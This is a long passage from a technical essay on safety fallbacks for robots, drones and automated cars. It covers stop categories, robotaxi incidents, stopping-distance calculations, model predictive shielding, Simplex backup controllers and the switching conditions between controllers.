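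The stop category affects where the arm ends up. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can, while in category 1 it stays on the path. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* adds that inertia keeps the joints turning after the power goes off, so the brakes must act as soon as the power is cut. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. This makes sense because a controlled stop relies on the controller, which may have failed. On other machines, the installer chooses the category. ManualsLib's copy of ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lists categories 0 and 1 as options for both protective and emergency stops.

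If a shield can choose "stop" as an action, its model needs to match the type of stop the hardware makes. If the model assumes that the arm stays on its path but the hardware makes a category 0 stop, the arm may swing into something that the model treated as out of reach.

A motionless robot arm is safe only until it moves again. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a case in which a worker cleaned part of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its programme, and the robot struck the worker.

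A drone can't safely cut its power in the air. Common autopilots let the operator choose between hovering, returning to the launch point and landing, and the best choice depends on what has failed. If the drone has lost its radio link, it can usually still return. If it has lost its position reading, it can neither return nor hold its place against the wind, and landing immediately may be the only option. If the battery is nearly empty, a long flight home is the worst choice.

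An aircraft in forward flight cannot stop. Automatic ground collision avoidance compares a fighter's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands control back. The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The manoeuvre suits a single, precisely defined hazard, hitting the ground, and would not help against another aircraft approaching from above.

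Stopping can also be dangerous. An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose to readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop, it typically returns to a rate that the patient and doctor have set in advance. Switching the pump off would be a poor fallback because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. The preset rate can still be wrong for someone whose glucose is already low, so the pump also has to alert the user.

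A car that can no longer drive itself makes a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual manoeuvre as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. The name "minimal risk" is misleading because nobody has to show that the remaining risk is the lowest achievable. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, as Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

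### Putting several fallbacks in order

In Zhong and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, the robot generates 8 or 16 possible movements, and the shield removes any that break a physical or geometric rule. If none are left, the robot stops with a braking manoeuvre that engineers checked in advance, then reverses, replans and finally calls a human.

The instructions are to try these steps in order "until one succeeds". But Zhong and colleagues state that the braking manoeuvre is always available as long as the shield's model is valid. If coming to a standstill counts as success, the first step then always succeeds and the robot never reaches the other three.

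Perhaps the later steps are for cases where the stop fails. By Zhong and colleagues' reasoning, this happens only if the model is wrong, for instance because the robot is carrying a load the engineers didn't allow for. But reversing and replanning then depend on the same faulty model, so the robot should call a human immediately.

More plausibly, "success" means that the robot can continue its task. The stop then keeps the robot safe, and the other steps get it moving again. A designer who adopts this list would do well to write it as two procedures. In the first, the robot stops and stays stopped, whatever else happens. In the second, it tries to recover, and the shield checks every recovery movement as it would any other. This check matters for the reverse manoeuvre, which the robot replays from its record of past states, because a person may now be standing in a route that was clear ten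 seconds ago.

The order of the recovery steps is also questionable, because it seems safer to replan first and reverse only if that fails. The robot may have found no permitted movement simply because all 16 candidates were bad. When it replans, it generates more candidates, varies them more widely and looks less far ahead, and it can do this while standing still. Reversing means moving a robot that has just run out of permitted movements.

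Zhong and colleagues tested the framework on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 600 runs of each version. Without a shield, 18% of runs included a collision and 12% ended with the robot stuck. Adding the shield lowered collisions to 4% of runs but raised the share that ended with the robot stuck to 17%. The full framework also uses a learned model to choose among the permitted movements. With it, the robot had collisions in 3% of runs and got stuck in 9%. It completed 62% of the tasks, compared with 54% without a shield.

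We can learn little about the four steps from these results. Zhong and colleagues say that designers should report how often a robot reaches each step, but they give only a single fallback rate, 8% for the full framework. They also report a human intervention rate of 12%. If both figures are shares of runs, as the caption indicates, at least some interventions happened without a fallback, so we can't work out from these figures how often the robot reached the last step. They also did not compare different orders of the steps. A stationary arm in a simulator doesn't block anyone, so the tests leave out most of the harm that a stop can do on a road.

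### Vehicles that stopped in the wrong place

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 publicly documented incidents, most involving automated cars in US cities, and sorted them by which part of the software fell short: perception (recognising the situation, such as an emergency scene), planning (choosing a movement or stopping place) or control (carrying out that choice). They assigned five incidents to perception, six to planning and seven to control, counting seven of the 11 in two categories.

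Several of the incidents show that a stop can endanger people outside the vehicle. In 2026 a robotaxi reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a neighbourhood with narrow streets and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic where they stopped, including on a ramp, and police officers had to move them. These cars did make a minimal risk manoeuvre, but they stopped in unsuitable places.

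The collection is limited as evidence about stopping. Tandon and colleagues present all 11 cases as stopping incidents, but in four of them the vehicle caused trouble by moving. One drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines, for example, and another drove away from police officers. Five of the 11 come from a single hearing in the California State Assembly, and one involves a food delivery robot. The researchers worked from news reports and public records, so the categories are their best guess at what happened inside the software. They describe the collection as a small sample. It can't be used to estimate how often a stop does harm, because nobody counted the stops that caused no trouble.

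Most of their proposed remedies are meant to help vehicles understand people, for example by interpreting police gestures and spoken instructions. These might have helped in Austin, where first responders had to steer the robotaxi out of the way by hand, but they would do less for a car that has lost the ability to drive.

### A whole fleet at a standstill

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stood on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports in *Fortune* that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The Associated Press reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic but that nobody was injured.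 One passenger saw a message on the car's screen saying staff would arrive in about five minutes. When no one came, the passenger pressed the emergency button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out alone.

Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. Reuters (2026) reported that the cars were unable to move and that the cause was still under investigation. We don't know whether the cars' software was following a rule when it stopped them in the traffic lanes or whether the malfunction prevented them from stopping anywhere else. If they could have stopped elsewhere, a better rule for picking a stopping place might have prevented much of the disruption. If they had lost the ability to steer, they needed a backup controller that didn't share the fault.

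Either way, the event shows why testing a fallback on one car is not enough. Suppose each of 500 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on a given evening. If the stalls are independent, a hundred cars will practically never stall at once. A shared server, map or software update makes the stalls dependent, and then a hundred cars may need the same hard shoulders and few recovery staff. A power cut in San Francisco also left robotaxis standing in the road. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), Chinese authorities stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles, and the suspension also affected Baidu's competitors.

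### Injuries from hard braking

A stop can also injure the people inside the vehicle. TechCrunch obtained workplace injury records for test drivers in automated cars from Waymo and Zoox. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that the records include at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that eleven of the 2025 injuries were to people working for Waymo's contractor, and that one driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.

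Many of these stops were unnecessary. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. Test drivers at Zoox told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and made the car stop suddenly and dangerously. Only the stops caused by a shutdown are clearly fallbacks. Braking for imaginary debris may be an error in the ordinary driving software, and the reports don't separate the two. They also omit how far the drivers travelled, and the records are incomplete because companies have to report only some injuries.

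"Brake" is too vague a predefined action for a car, just as "stop" is for a robot arm. The fallback should specify how hard the car brakes for each kind of trigger. If an obstacle is ten metres ahead, the car may have to brake as hard as it can. If the computer has merely failed to finish a calculation and the road was clear a moment ago, a gentler stop reduces the risk of whiplash and gives the driver behind more time to react.

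### A car that moved after it had stopped

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane had struck her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, it started its minimal risk manoeuvre. It reached 7.7 mph before its left front wheel began to spin because the pedestrian's body was holding the car back. The wheel slip put the software into a restricted mode 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the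 car stopped three seconds later. If the slip had not triggered this mode, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The car moved because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact (Fortune, 2024). Pulling over would have been a sensible response to a side impact. Exponent also found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so a fallback triggered only by a component failure would not have started.

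In Koopman's timeline of this crash, the car stopped too late to prevent the impact, but the dragging began when it left that stopped state for one its designers considered safer. If anything, the case supports staying stopped. Tandon and colleagues include it among their examples and write that the sudden stop caused more harm, which the timeline doesn't support.

It also shows what can go wrong with a fixed order of fallbacks. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, and Cruise had already come into conflict with the city over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. But this order is safe only if the car can move without hurting anyone. After a collision, the car may be unable to determine this, because its sensors have difficulty detecting people close to it or underneath it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff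 before moving again. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

The check that ended the dragging was much simpler than recognising a pedestrian. The software detected that a wheel's rotation didn't match the car's movement, and slowed the car to a stop without identifying the cause. A similar rule that kept the car still after any contact with an unidentified cause could have prevented the dragging.

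### Whether a stop is still the least bad choice

A defender of stopping can reply that these incidents have to be weighed against the crashes that stopping prevents, which never make the news. The overall safety record of robotaxis gives this argument some support. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo bases its safety figures on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found about 65% fewer crashes, according to Engadget.

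But these figures cover everything the cars do, and fallbacks take up only a tiny part of the mileage. The figures would look much the same if the cars drove well but stopped badly. They also leave out much of the harm that a bad stop can cause. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers removed reports in which no real crash took place, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything doesn't affect the result.

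Whether stopping is the least bad choice depends on the alternatives available at that moment. As a rough example, suppose that a car standing in its lane has a 0.01% chance of a serious crash every minute. Pulling over carries an immediate risk of 0.1%, because a sensor has failed, but lowers the later risk to 0.001% a minute. After m minutes, the total risk is about 0.01m% for staying in the lane and (0.1 + 0.001m)% for pulling over, so pulling over is safer if the car will be standing for more than about 11 minutes.

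With these invented numbers, the car should stay where it is if help arrives in five minutes, the wait shown on the screen in Wuhan. If help takes two hours, staying in the lane carries a risk of 1.2%, compared with 0.22% for pulling over. After a collision like the one in San Francisco, the immediate risk of moving is much higher because someone may be under the car. If that risk is 1%, pulling over is safer only if help takes more than about 111 minutes, and someone should have looked under the car by then. The calculation treats all serious crashes as equally bad, and a designer would have to add the harm from delaying an ambulance.

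Operators could replace the invented numbers with real ones by recording every fallback, including those that caused no trouble. Each record would need to include what triggered the fallback, where the vehicle stopped, how hard it braked, how long it stood there, and whether anyone hit it or had to wait behind it. Operators could then replay the same moments in a simulator with a different fallback, such as driving on slowly to the next side street. If stopping led to less harm overall, including harm to people outside the vehicle, that would be good evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if the result held separately for motorways, narrow streets and emergency scenes, since a stop that is safe on average may be a bad rule for one of them.

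## Checking that the fallback can still succeed when it starts

A stop protects a car only if enough road is left to stop in. Every predefined fallback likewise works only from some states, so the shield has to start it before the machine leaves them.

### Recoverable states and stopping distances

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety rule or operating limit. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible ones. If the backup controller takes over in any of them, the machine stays within that subset from then on. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall ten metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything. But its brakes can no longer prevent the crash, so the state isn't recoverable.

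For a car that brakes in a straight line, a formula gives the distance it needs:

d = v × t + v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the trigger and the start of braking, and b is the deceleration. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m to stop. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m.

Suppose the shield starts braking when an obstacle is 30 m away. On the dry road, the car stops with 3.75 m to spare. On the wet road, it is still moving at about 9.5 m/s when it reaches the obstacle, because the trigger came 15 m too late. The designer could move the trigger to 45 m or limit the speed in rain to 12 m/s, at which the car needs exactly 30 m to stop on the wet road.

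A shield checks only at intervals, so it also has to allow for what the machine does before the next check. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must not pass a point e on the track. The train may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

where x is its position, T is the longest time between two decisions, A is its acceleration and B its braking. The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for the time T, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. The safety proof rests on a simpler condition, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which holds at the start and which every permitted decision preserves.

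We can apply the same rule to the car on the dry road, adding its half-second delay. If the shield checks every 0.1 s, the car may hold its speed of 15 m/s as long as the obstacle is at least 27.75 m away. It may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the obstacle is at least about 28.4 m away. At 28 m, the shield blocks acceleration but lets the car keep its speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a cruder method that needs no prediction. The designer shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. The backup controller takes over as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region.

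Always assuming weak brakes is safe, but a car that allows for only 3 m/s² brakes far too early on dry roads. The shields that Feng and colleagues design can learn the braking strength during the drive. In one version, the real acceleration equals θ times the commanded acceleration plus a constant φ, and the shield uses bounds on both unknowns. If our car commands 6 m/s² of braking, and θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.6, the real braking is at least 0.6 × 6 − 0.6 = 3 m/s². If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.4, this minimum rises to 5 m/s², and the stopping distance the shield must allow for falls from 45 m to 30 m.

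This version treats θ and φ as constants, so a car that learned them on dry asphalt would still use them on the next wet stretch. Feng and colleagues have another version for a track whose slope varies, which gives a measurement less weight the further the train has travelled since taking it. That version needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. A road's grip can drop within a metre, so a car would need some other safeguard, such as going back to 3 m/s² whenever it rains.

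### Model predictive shielding

No short formula gives the recoverable states of a car that also steers, or of a drone among buildings. Model predictive shielding finds out by simulation, at every step, whether the backup controller would still succeed:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the state that the action leads to.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for up to k steps.
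4. If every simulated state is safe and the machine ends in a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill, the machine carries out the proposed action.
5. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately.

The last step works because the shield let the machine enter its present state only after a simulation showed that the backup controller could bring it to safety from there. If the new proposal fails the check, the shield can still use that earlier plan.

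The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, for example parked. Suppose it is in a recoverable state now. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is recoverable, because the check only passes actions that lead to a recoverable state. If the action fails the check, the machine instead takes one step of a backup plan that ends in safety. The rest of the plan still ends in safety, so the next state is recoverable too. The machine therefore never leaves the recoverable states, whatever the main controller proposes.

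The argument assumes that the model covers everything that can happen, including the worst wind and the weakest brakes, and that the backup controller and all the hardware it uses work. The final state must also stay safe for as long as the machine remains in it, and a machine stopped in a traffic lane may not stay safe. Finally, the shield must act on time, though a late calculation does little harm if the program treats it as a failed check and follows the earlier plan.

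In model predictive shielding, a short horizon can make the shield too cautious, because a simulation that ends before the machine has reached safety counts as a failure. With risk values, a short horizon had the opposite effect, since an action looked safe if its danger lay beyond the horizon. On the wet road, the car needs 5.5 seconds, or 55 steps of 0.1 s, to stop from 15 m/s. With k = 40, the shield would still prevent a crash, but it would reject every action at that speed and keep the car slower than necessary.

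### When safety depends on other drivers

The result of braking also depends on what other nearby drivers do. If the shield assumes that another driver may swerve into the car at any moment, almost no state is recoverable. If it relies on a learned prediction of human behaviour, it offers no protection against behaviour missing from the data.

Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, take a position between these two. They generally let the human do anything, but assume people act to avoid an accident when they can. The designer specifies a backup action for the robot that other drivers will expect, and a set of evasive actions for the human. If the human can no longer guarantee their own safety, the shield assumes they take some action from this set. In the main experiments, the robot's backup was to brake without turning. The human's set contained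 every combination of braking at 50% to 100% of the robot's rate and steering up to 18 degrees to either side.

The simulation in step 3 then has to follow a set of possible futures, one for each combination of human actions. The shield accepts the robot's action only if every future avoids a collision and ends with both vehicles at rest. The set is somewhat larger than necessary to keep the calculation fast, so the shield rejects some safe actions. It accepts no unsafe ones as long as people behave as assumed, but a driver who is looking at a phone may not. Inala and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "safety modulo fault", and add that the term doesn't assign blame to the driver.

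The researchers tested the shield in a driving simulation with three tasks in which a robot and a human competed to get through first: two merging lanes, an intersection, and a left turn across oncoming traffic. They compared three robot controllers: one that drove straight for its goal and ignored people, the same controller with the shield, and a planner that tried to avoid collisions and predicted that the human would keep going at the same speed. They ran 100 simulations with artificial humans, whose movements came from a standard model of pedestrians. They then asked 18 people to steer the human's car with the arrow keys, put safety first, and try to beat the robot.

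With the artificial humans, the unshielded controller collided very often. The planner collided less often but took much longer to reach the goal. The shielded controller never collided and was only slightly slower than the unshielded one. But the researchers had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible while staying safe with these same artificial humans, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that it would be safe with anyone else.

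With real people, the shielded controller was still much faster than the planner, but the planner was somewhat safer, so the shield did not prevent every collision. Inala and colleagues attribute this to the aggressive settings and expect that more cautious ones, fitted to real drivers, would restore safety, but they did not test this. They also state in their introduction that the robot avoids accidents with both real and simulated humans, which is more than the results support. People at a keyboard are also in no danger, so they may take chances that they wouldn't take on a road.

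The study also shows that the designer can swap the backup action without changing the rest of the shield. On a simulated highway with an on-ramp, the researchers replaced braking in the lane with pulling over to the right. The shielded robot had no collisions with artificial humans and was again much faster than the planner.

They then marked the intersection in the left-turn task as a no-stop zone. If the robot is inside the zone, the new backup keeps driving and brakes only after the robot has completely left it. The robot was always safe with either backup, but the original one sometimes stopped it in the intersection. The new one never did, though the robot took slightly longer to reach its goal.

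A backup that drives on before braking needs more room. Suppose a car 5 m long enters a 20 m intersection at 15 m/s. To clear the intersection and then brake at 6 m/s², it needs 25 + 18.75 = 43.75 m, compared with 26.25 m for an immediate stop. If a queue begins just beyond the intersection, the car has to stop before entering. The shield needs no separate rule for this, because the simulated backup runs into the queue and the check fails.

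### When the machine doesn't match its model

The induction proves safety for the modeled machine. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. They calculated the recoverable states in advance for many ranges of path curvature, so the shield only has to look up the ranges that apply to the path ahead while driving. The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

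To test the shield, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering. In a simulation with the same equations as the shield's model, predicting the robot's position one step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep it within 0.98 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors, the same one-step check let the robot stray up to 3.3 m, and the real robot strayed up to 11.4 m.

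The shield worked better when it predicted further ahead where the robot would be if it continued the proposed action, because it then intervened earlier. Ten steps were enough in the realistic simulator, but on the real robot there were still three violations in 129 interventions. With 15 steps (0.75 s), there were no violations in 70 interventions, and the robot never strayed more than 0.68 m. Zero violations in 70 interventions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so the drop in the greatest distance is the stronger evidence.

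With a look-ahead of 12 steps, the shield then supervised a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and needed about one short intervention per run. But the researchers found this number of steps by trial, and a heavier load or wet pavement might require a different number. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the advance calculation, so that the margin would be derived from a proof.

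### Where the backup controller comes from

A designer can write the backup controller by hand, as Inala and colleagues did, which makes its behaviour easy to explain to passengers and investigators. But a simple backup may recover the machine from fewer states than a better one could, which would force the shield to intervene earlier and more often.

Jäger and colleagues searched for better backups. They took a standard path-following method and calculated which states the robot could recover from under each of 24 combinations of the method's settings. Each calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop. They kept two combinations: the slower one could recover the robot from more states, and the faster one got it back to the path sooner. The shield accepts an action if either backup could still succeed. In the idealised simulation, this let the main controller stray 0.44 m on average before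 the shield took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with one backup alone. However, all three violations on the real robot with a ten-step look-ahead happened with both backups installed, when the shield switched to the faster one during a recovery.

A solver can also generate the backup. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, start from a recovery deadline and have the solver look for a controller that meets it from the largest possible region of safe states. They measure the distance from the desired state with a Lyapunov function, V = xᵀPx, which behaves like a store of energy. It is 0 at the desired state and grows with the deviation x. The solver looks for a controller K and a matrix P that satisfy

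(A − BK)ᵀ P (A − BK) < (1 − r) P

A describes how the deviation changes by itself, and B describes how the controller's commands change it. The inequality means V shrinks by at least the fraction r at every step. If V has to fall from 1 to 0.1 within 50 steps, (1 − r)⁵⁰ must be at most 0.1, so r must be at least 0.045. The method uses a linear approximation that is accurate only near one operating point, so the proof may not hold for a machine far from that point.

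Another approach, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), is to simulate the backup controller while the system operates, so nobody has to verify it beforehand. The system can revert at any time to the most recent path it has computed to be safe. The guarantee then comes from that stored path and is only as reliable as the model used to compute it.

Generated backups can violate a safety proof's assumptions about other people. Inala and colleagues' proof, for example, holds only if the human expects the robot's backup action. A solver that considers only the robot's own movements might find that a sharp swerve avoids an obstacle better than braking, but the driver in the next lane would not expect it.

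### Safety arguments that hold for any controller

The induction does not depend on how the main controller works, so in principle engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analyse when this holds for a shield that must estimate the machine's state from imperfect sensors.

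The first condition is that the main controller cannot bypass the shield. Every action it sends to the motors must be on the permitted list, or the fallback starts. An exception for when the controller reports high confidence would break this rule, because a bad controller could always report high confidence.

The second condition is that the whole list must contain no unsafe actions. It isn't enough for the shield to be reliable about each action separately. Suppose a shield wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions and the controller proposes another action after every rejection. If ten proposals are all unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that the shield accepts one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. With 50 proposals it is 0.92. Retrying adds no risk if the errors always occur together, but a designer can seldom assume that they do.

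If the shield meets both conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most

Γ + Σε + η

whatever the controller does. Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range that the shield considers possible. Σε adds up, over all steps, the probability that the shield makes an error in working out the list. η is the remaining risk in the design itself, including the risk that the fallback fails. If the shield tests actions by random sampling with an error probability of 0.001 per step, Σε reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and the bound is useless. They therefore recommend an exact calculation, which makes every ε zero and leaves only Γ + η.

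Γ is easy to underestimate. If the shield combines 13 independent measurements, and each has a range that contains the true value with probability 0.95, the probability that all 13 ranges contain their true values is only 0.51.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no shield can overcome. Take the car at 15 m/s with an obstacle 46 m ahead. If it holds its speed for another 0.1 s, it has 44.5 m left, which is plenty on a dry road and half a metre too little on a wet one. Let α be the probability that the shield permits this on a wet road, β the probability that it refuses on a dry road, and δ a measure of how well the sensors can tell the two apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

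α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the designer wants α to be at most 0.05, β is at least 0.85. The shield then refuses a harmless action at least 85% of the time on dry roads.

The designer can avoid the dilemma by keeping the car off wet roads, or by having the shield permit only actions that are safe on both surfaces, such as starting to slow down. If no such action exists, the fallback has to start, and it must also work on both surfaces.

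The analysis is purely mathematical and assumes a reliable fallback, so η could easily be the largest term in the bound. The bound also covers only violations of the stated safety requirement. A worse controller triggers more fallbacks without raising the bound, but if the fallback is a stop in traffic, each stop can still block an ambulance or injure a passenger.

### Faults that disable both controllers

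A backup controller is of little use if the same fault disables both it and the main controller. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) study how such faults spread in an automated car. A neural network drives the car, and a simpler detector applies the brakes if the network misses an obstacle. The detector uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Designers normally keep the network's outputs out of the safety part of the system. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know which outputs the safety part could use without losing its guarantee.

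They draw the software as a graph in which arrows show where information, and therefore faults, can flow. Suppose a processing stage prepares data for the network's obstacle detector, and the safety detector starts using the same data. Let f₁ be the probability that a missed obstacle leads to a wrong driving command, and f₃ the probability that a fault in the shared stage also corrupts the safety detector. When the detectors are separate, the safety detector catches every such fault. When they share the stage, a failure gets through with probability f₁ × f₃. If f₁ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.2, that is 10% of the cases in which the fault has already made the network's detector miss an obstacle. They therefore rule out this kind of sharing.

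Bansal and colleagues do let the safety part use the network's lane detection, so that it can brake for obstacles in the car's own lane and respond more mildly to those in the next one. They count lane detection as independent of the network's obstacle detection because neither feeds into the other. In their experiments, though, a single neural network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the guarantee covers only cases where the lane detection is correct. But it makes both outputs more likely to be wrong at once, and the safety part could then mistake an obstacle straight ahead for one in another lane. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move.

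Nesti and colleagues separate the two controllers on one chip. They tested this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. One isolated part of the chip ran the neural network under Linux, and another read the sensors and ran the backup controller and the monitor. If Linux crashes or responds late, the monitor detects that no new command has arrived and switches to the backup. This separation guards against software faults and hacking. But both controllers still depend on the same chip and the same two angle sensors, so a loose sensor would give wrong readings to the network, the backup and the monitor. A brake that engages when the power goes off, like those on industrial robot arms, avoids some of these shared faults because it needs no working computer or sensor.

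### Switching back to the main controller

After the backup controller has brought the machine to safety, a Simplex system can return control to the main controller automatically. If it does so as soon as the condition that triggered the backup no longer holds, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Suppose a car follows a truck at exactly the distance that triggers the shield. The main controller accelerates, the backup brakes, the gap grows by a few centimetres, and the main controller accelerates again. With a check every 0.1 s, this can happen five times a second. The passengers feel a series of jerks, the brakes wear out sooner, and the log fills with interventions that last only a step or two.

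*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that alternating between controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each controller would be stable alone. A controller that eventually brings the machine to where it should be may first push it further away. If every switch comes during that first phase, the pushes add up.

The usual remedy is a stricter condition for switching back than for switching out. Nesti and colleagues calculate an instability index for the pendulum, of the same form as V above. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, where they can no longer be sure that it would succeed. The neural network gets control back only when the index drops below 0.1, a value they chose by trial. They explain that a full guarantee would require the monitor to predict the index one step ahead, since a single bad command could carry the pendulum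 past the point of recovery. They left out this prediction to save computing time and because the problem never occurred in their experiments.

Jäger and colleagues return control from the backup only when the robot is inside a small region around its path, much smaller than the region in which the backup can take over. They found no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed when they shrank the threshold for V that marks the edge of the return region by 10% and 20%. This doesn't show that one condition would work for switching in both directions, because even the full-sized return region was stricter than the condition for switching to the backup. They also measured the distance from the path, not the number of switches.

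*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* instead uses a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup keeps control. A fixed period is simple to program but can end while a gust is still pushing the machine, or continue long after the danger has passed. Jäger and colleagues avoid dwell times because they are too conservative. A designer can also combine the two approaches by requiring the machine to stay well inside the safe region for a second or two.

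None of these conditions repairs the main controller. In Jäger and colleagues' idealised simulation, the steering fault lasted three seconds and recovery took 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average, so in many runs the fault had probably ended by the time the main controller returned. If a camera has failed permanently, the main controller will make the same mistake again, and control will switch back and forth every few seconds. The shield should therefore also check that whatever triggered the fallback has ended, and count how often control has switched. After, say, three returns to the main controller in a minute, it could leave the backup in charge until a person approves a restart.

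## Handing control to a person on the spot

A human driver can handle some faults that disable every controller on board, because the driver doesn't depend on the car's sensors. If a loose camera gives wrong data to both the main controller and the backup, the driver can still look through the windscreen.

The driver may also know things that the shield's model leaves out. Suppose a police officer waves traffic across a solid white line to get it past a crash. A shield that forbids crossing the line would keep the car waiting, but a driver would understand the gesture and have the authority to follow it. Designers may not want software to decide by itself when to break a traffic rule. If a driver makes that decision and it turns out badly, the driver can explain it and be held responsible for it.

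Responsibility is a good reason for a handover only if the person has a real chance to decide. A driver who gets control half a second before a crash becomes responsible for something nobody could have prevented. Handovers also tend to come at bad moments. If the shield hands over control only when it has no permitted actions left, a driver who hasn't been watching the road has a few seconds to solve a problem for which the model has no acceptable solution.

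Most research on handovers concerns conditionally automated cars (Level 3 in SAE J3016). The car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person in the driving seat may do something else but must take over when a takeover request sounds. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time. The time budget is the time between the takeover request and when human control is needed.

If the car only has to brake, a working backup controller will nearly always do it better than a driver who first has to take over. In the stopping-distance formula from the previous section, the driver's takeover time replaces the half-second delay. At 15 m/s on a dry road, the car needs 26.25 m to stop by itself. It needs 45 + 18.75 = 63.75 m if the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, and 243.75 m if the driver takes 15 seconds. A handover is worth considering when the car has to do more than brake,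 or when it can no longer rely on its own controllers.

### The six stages of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself towards roadworks that its software can't handle, while the driver reads a message. The driver then has to:

1. notice the takeover request;
2. look at the road and the mirrors;
3. understand that the lane is closing and that a lorry is alongside;
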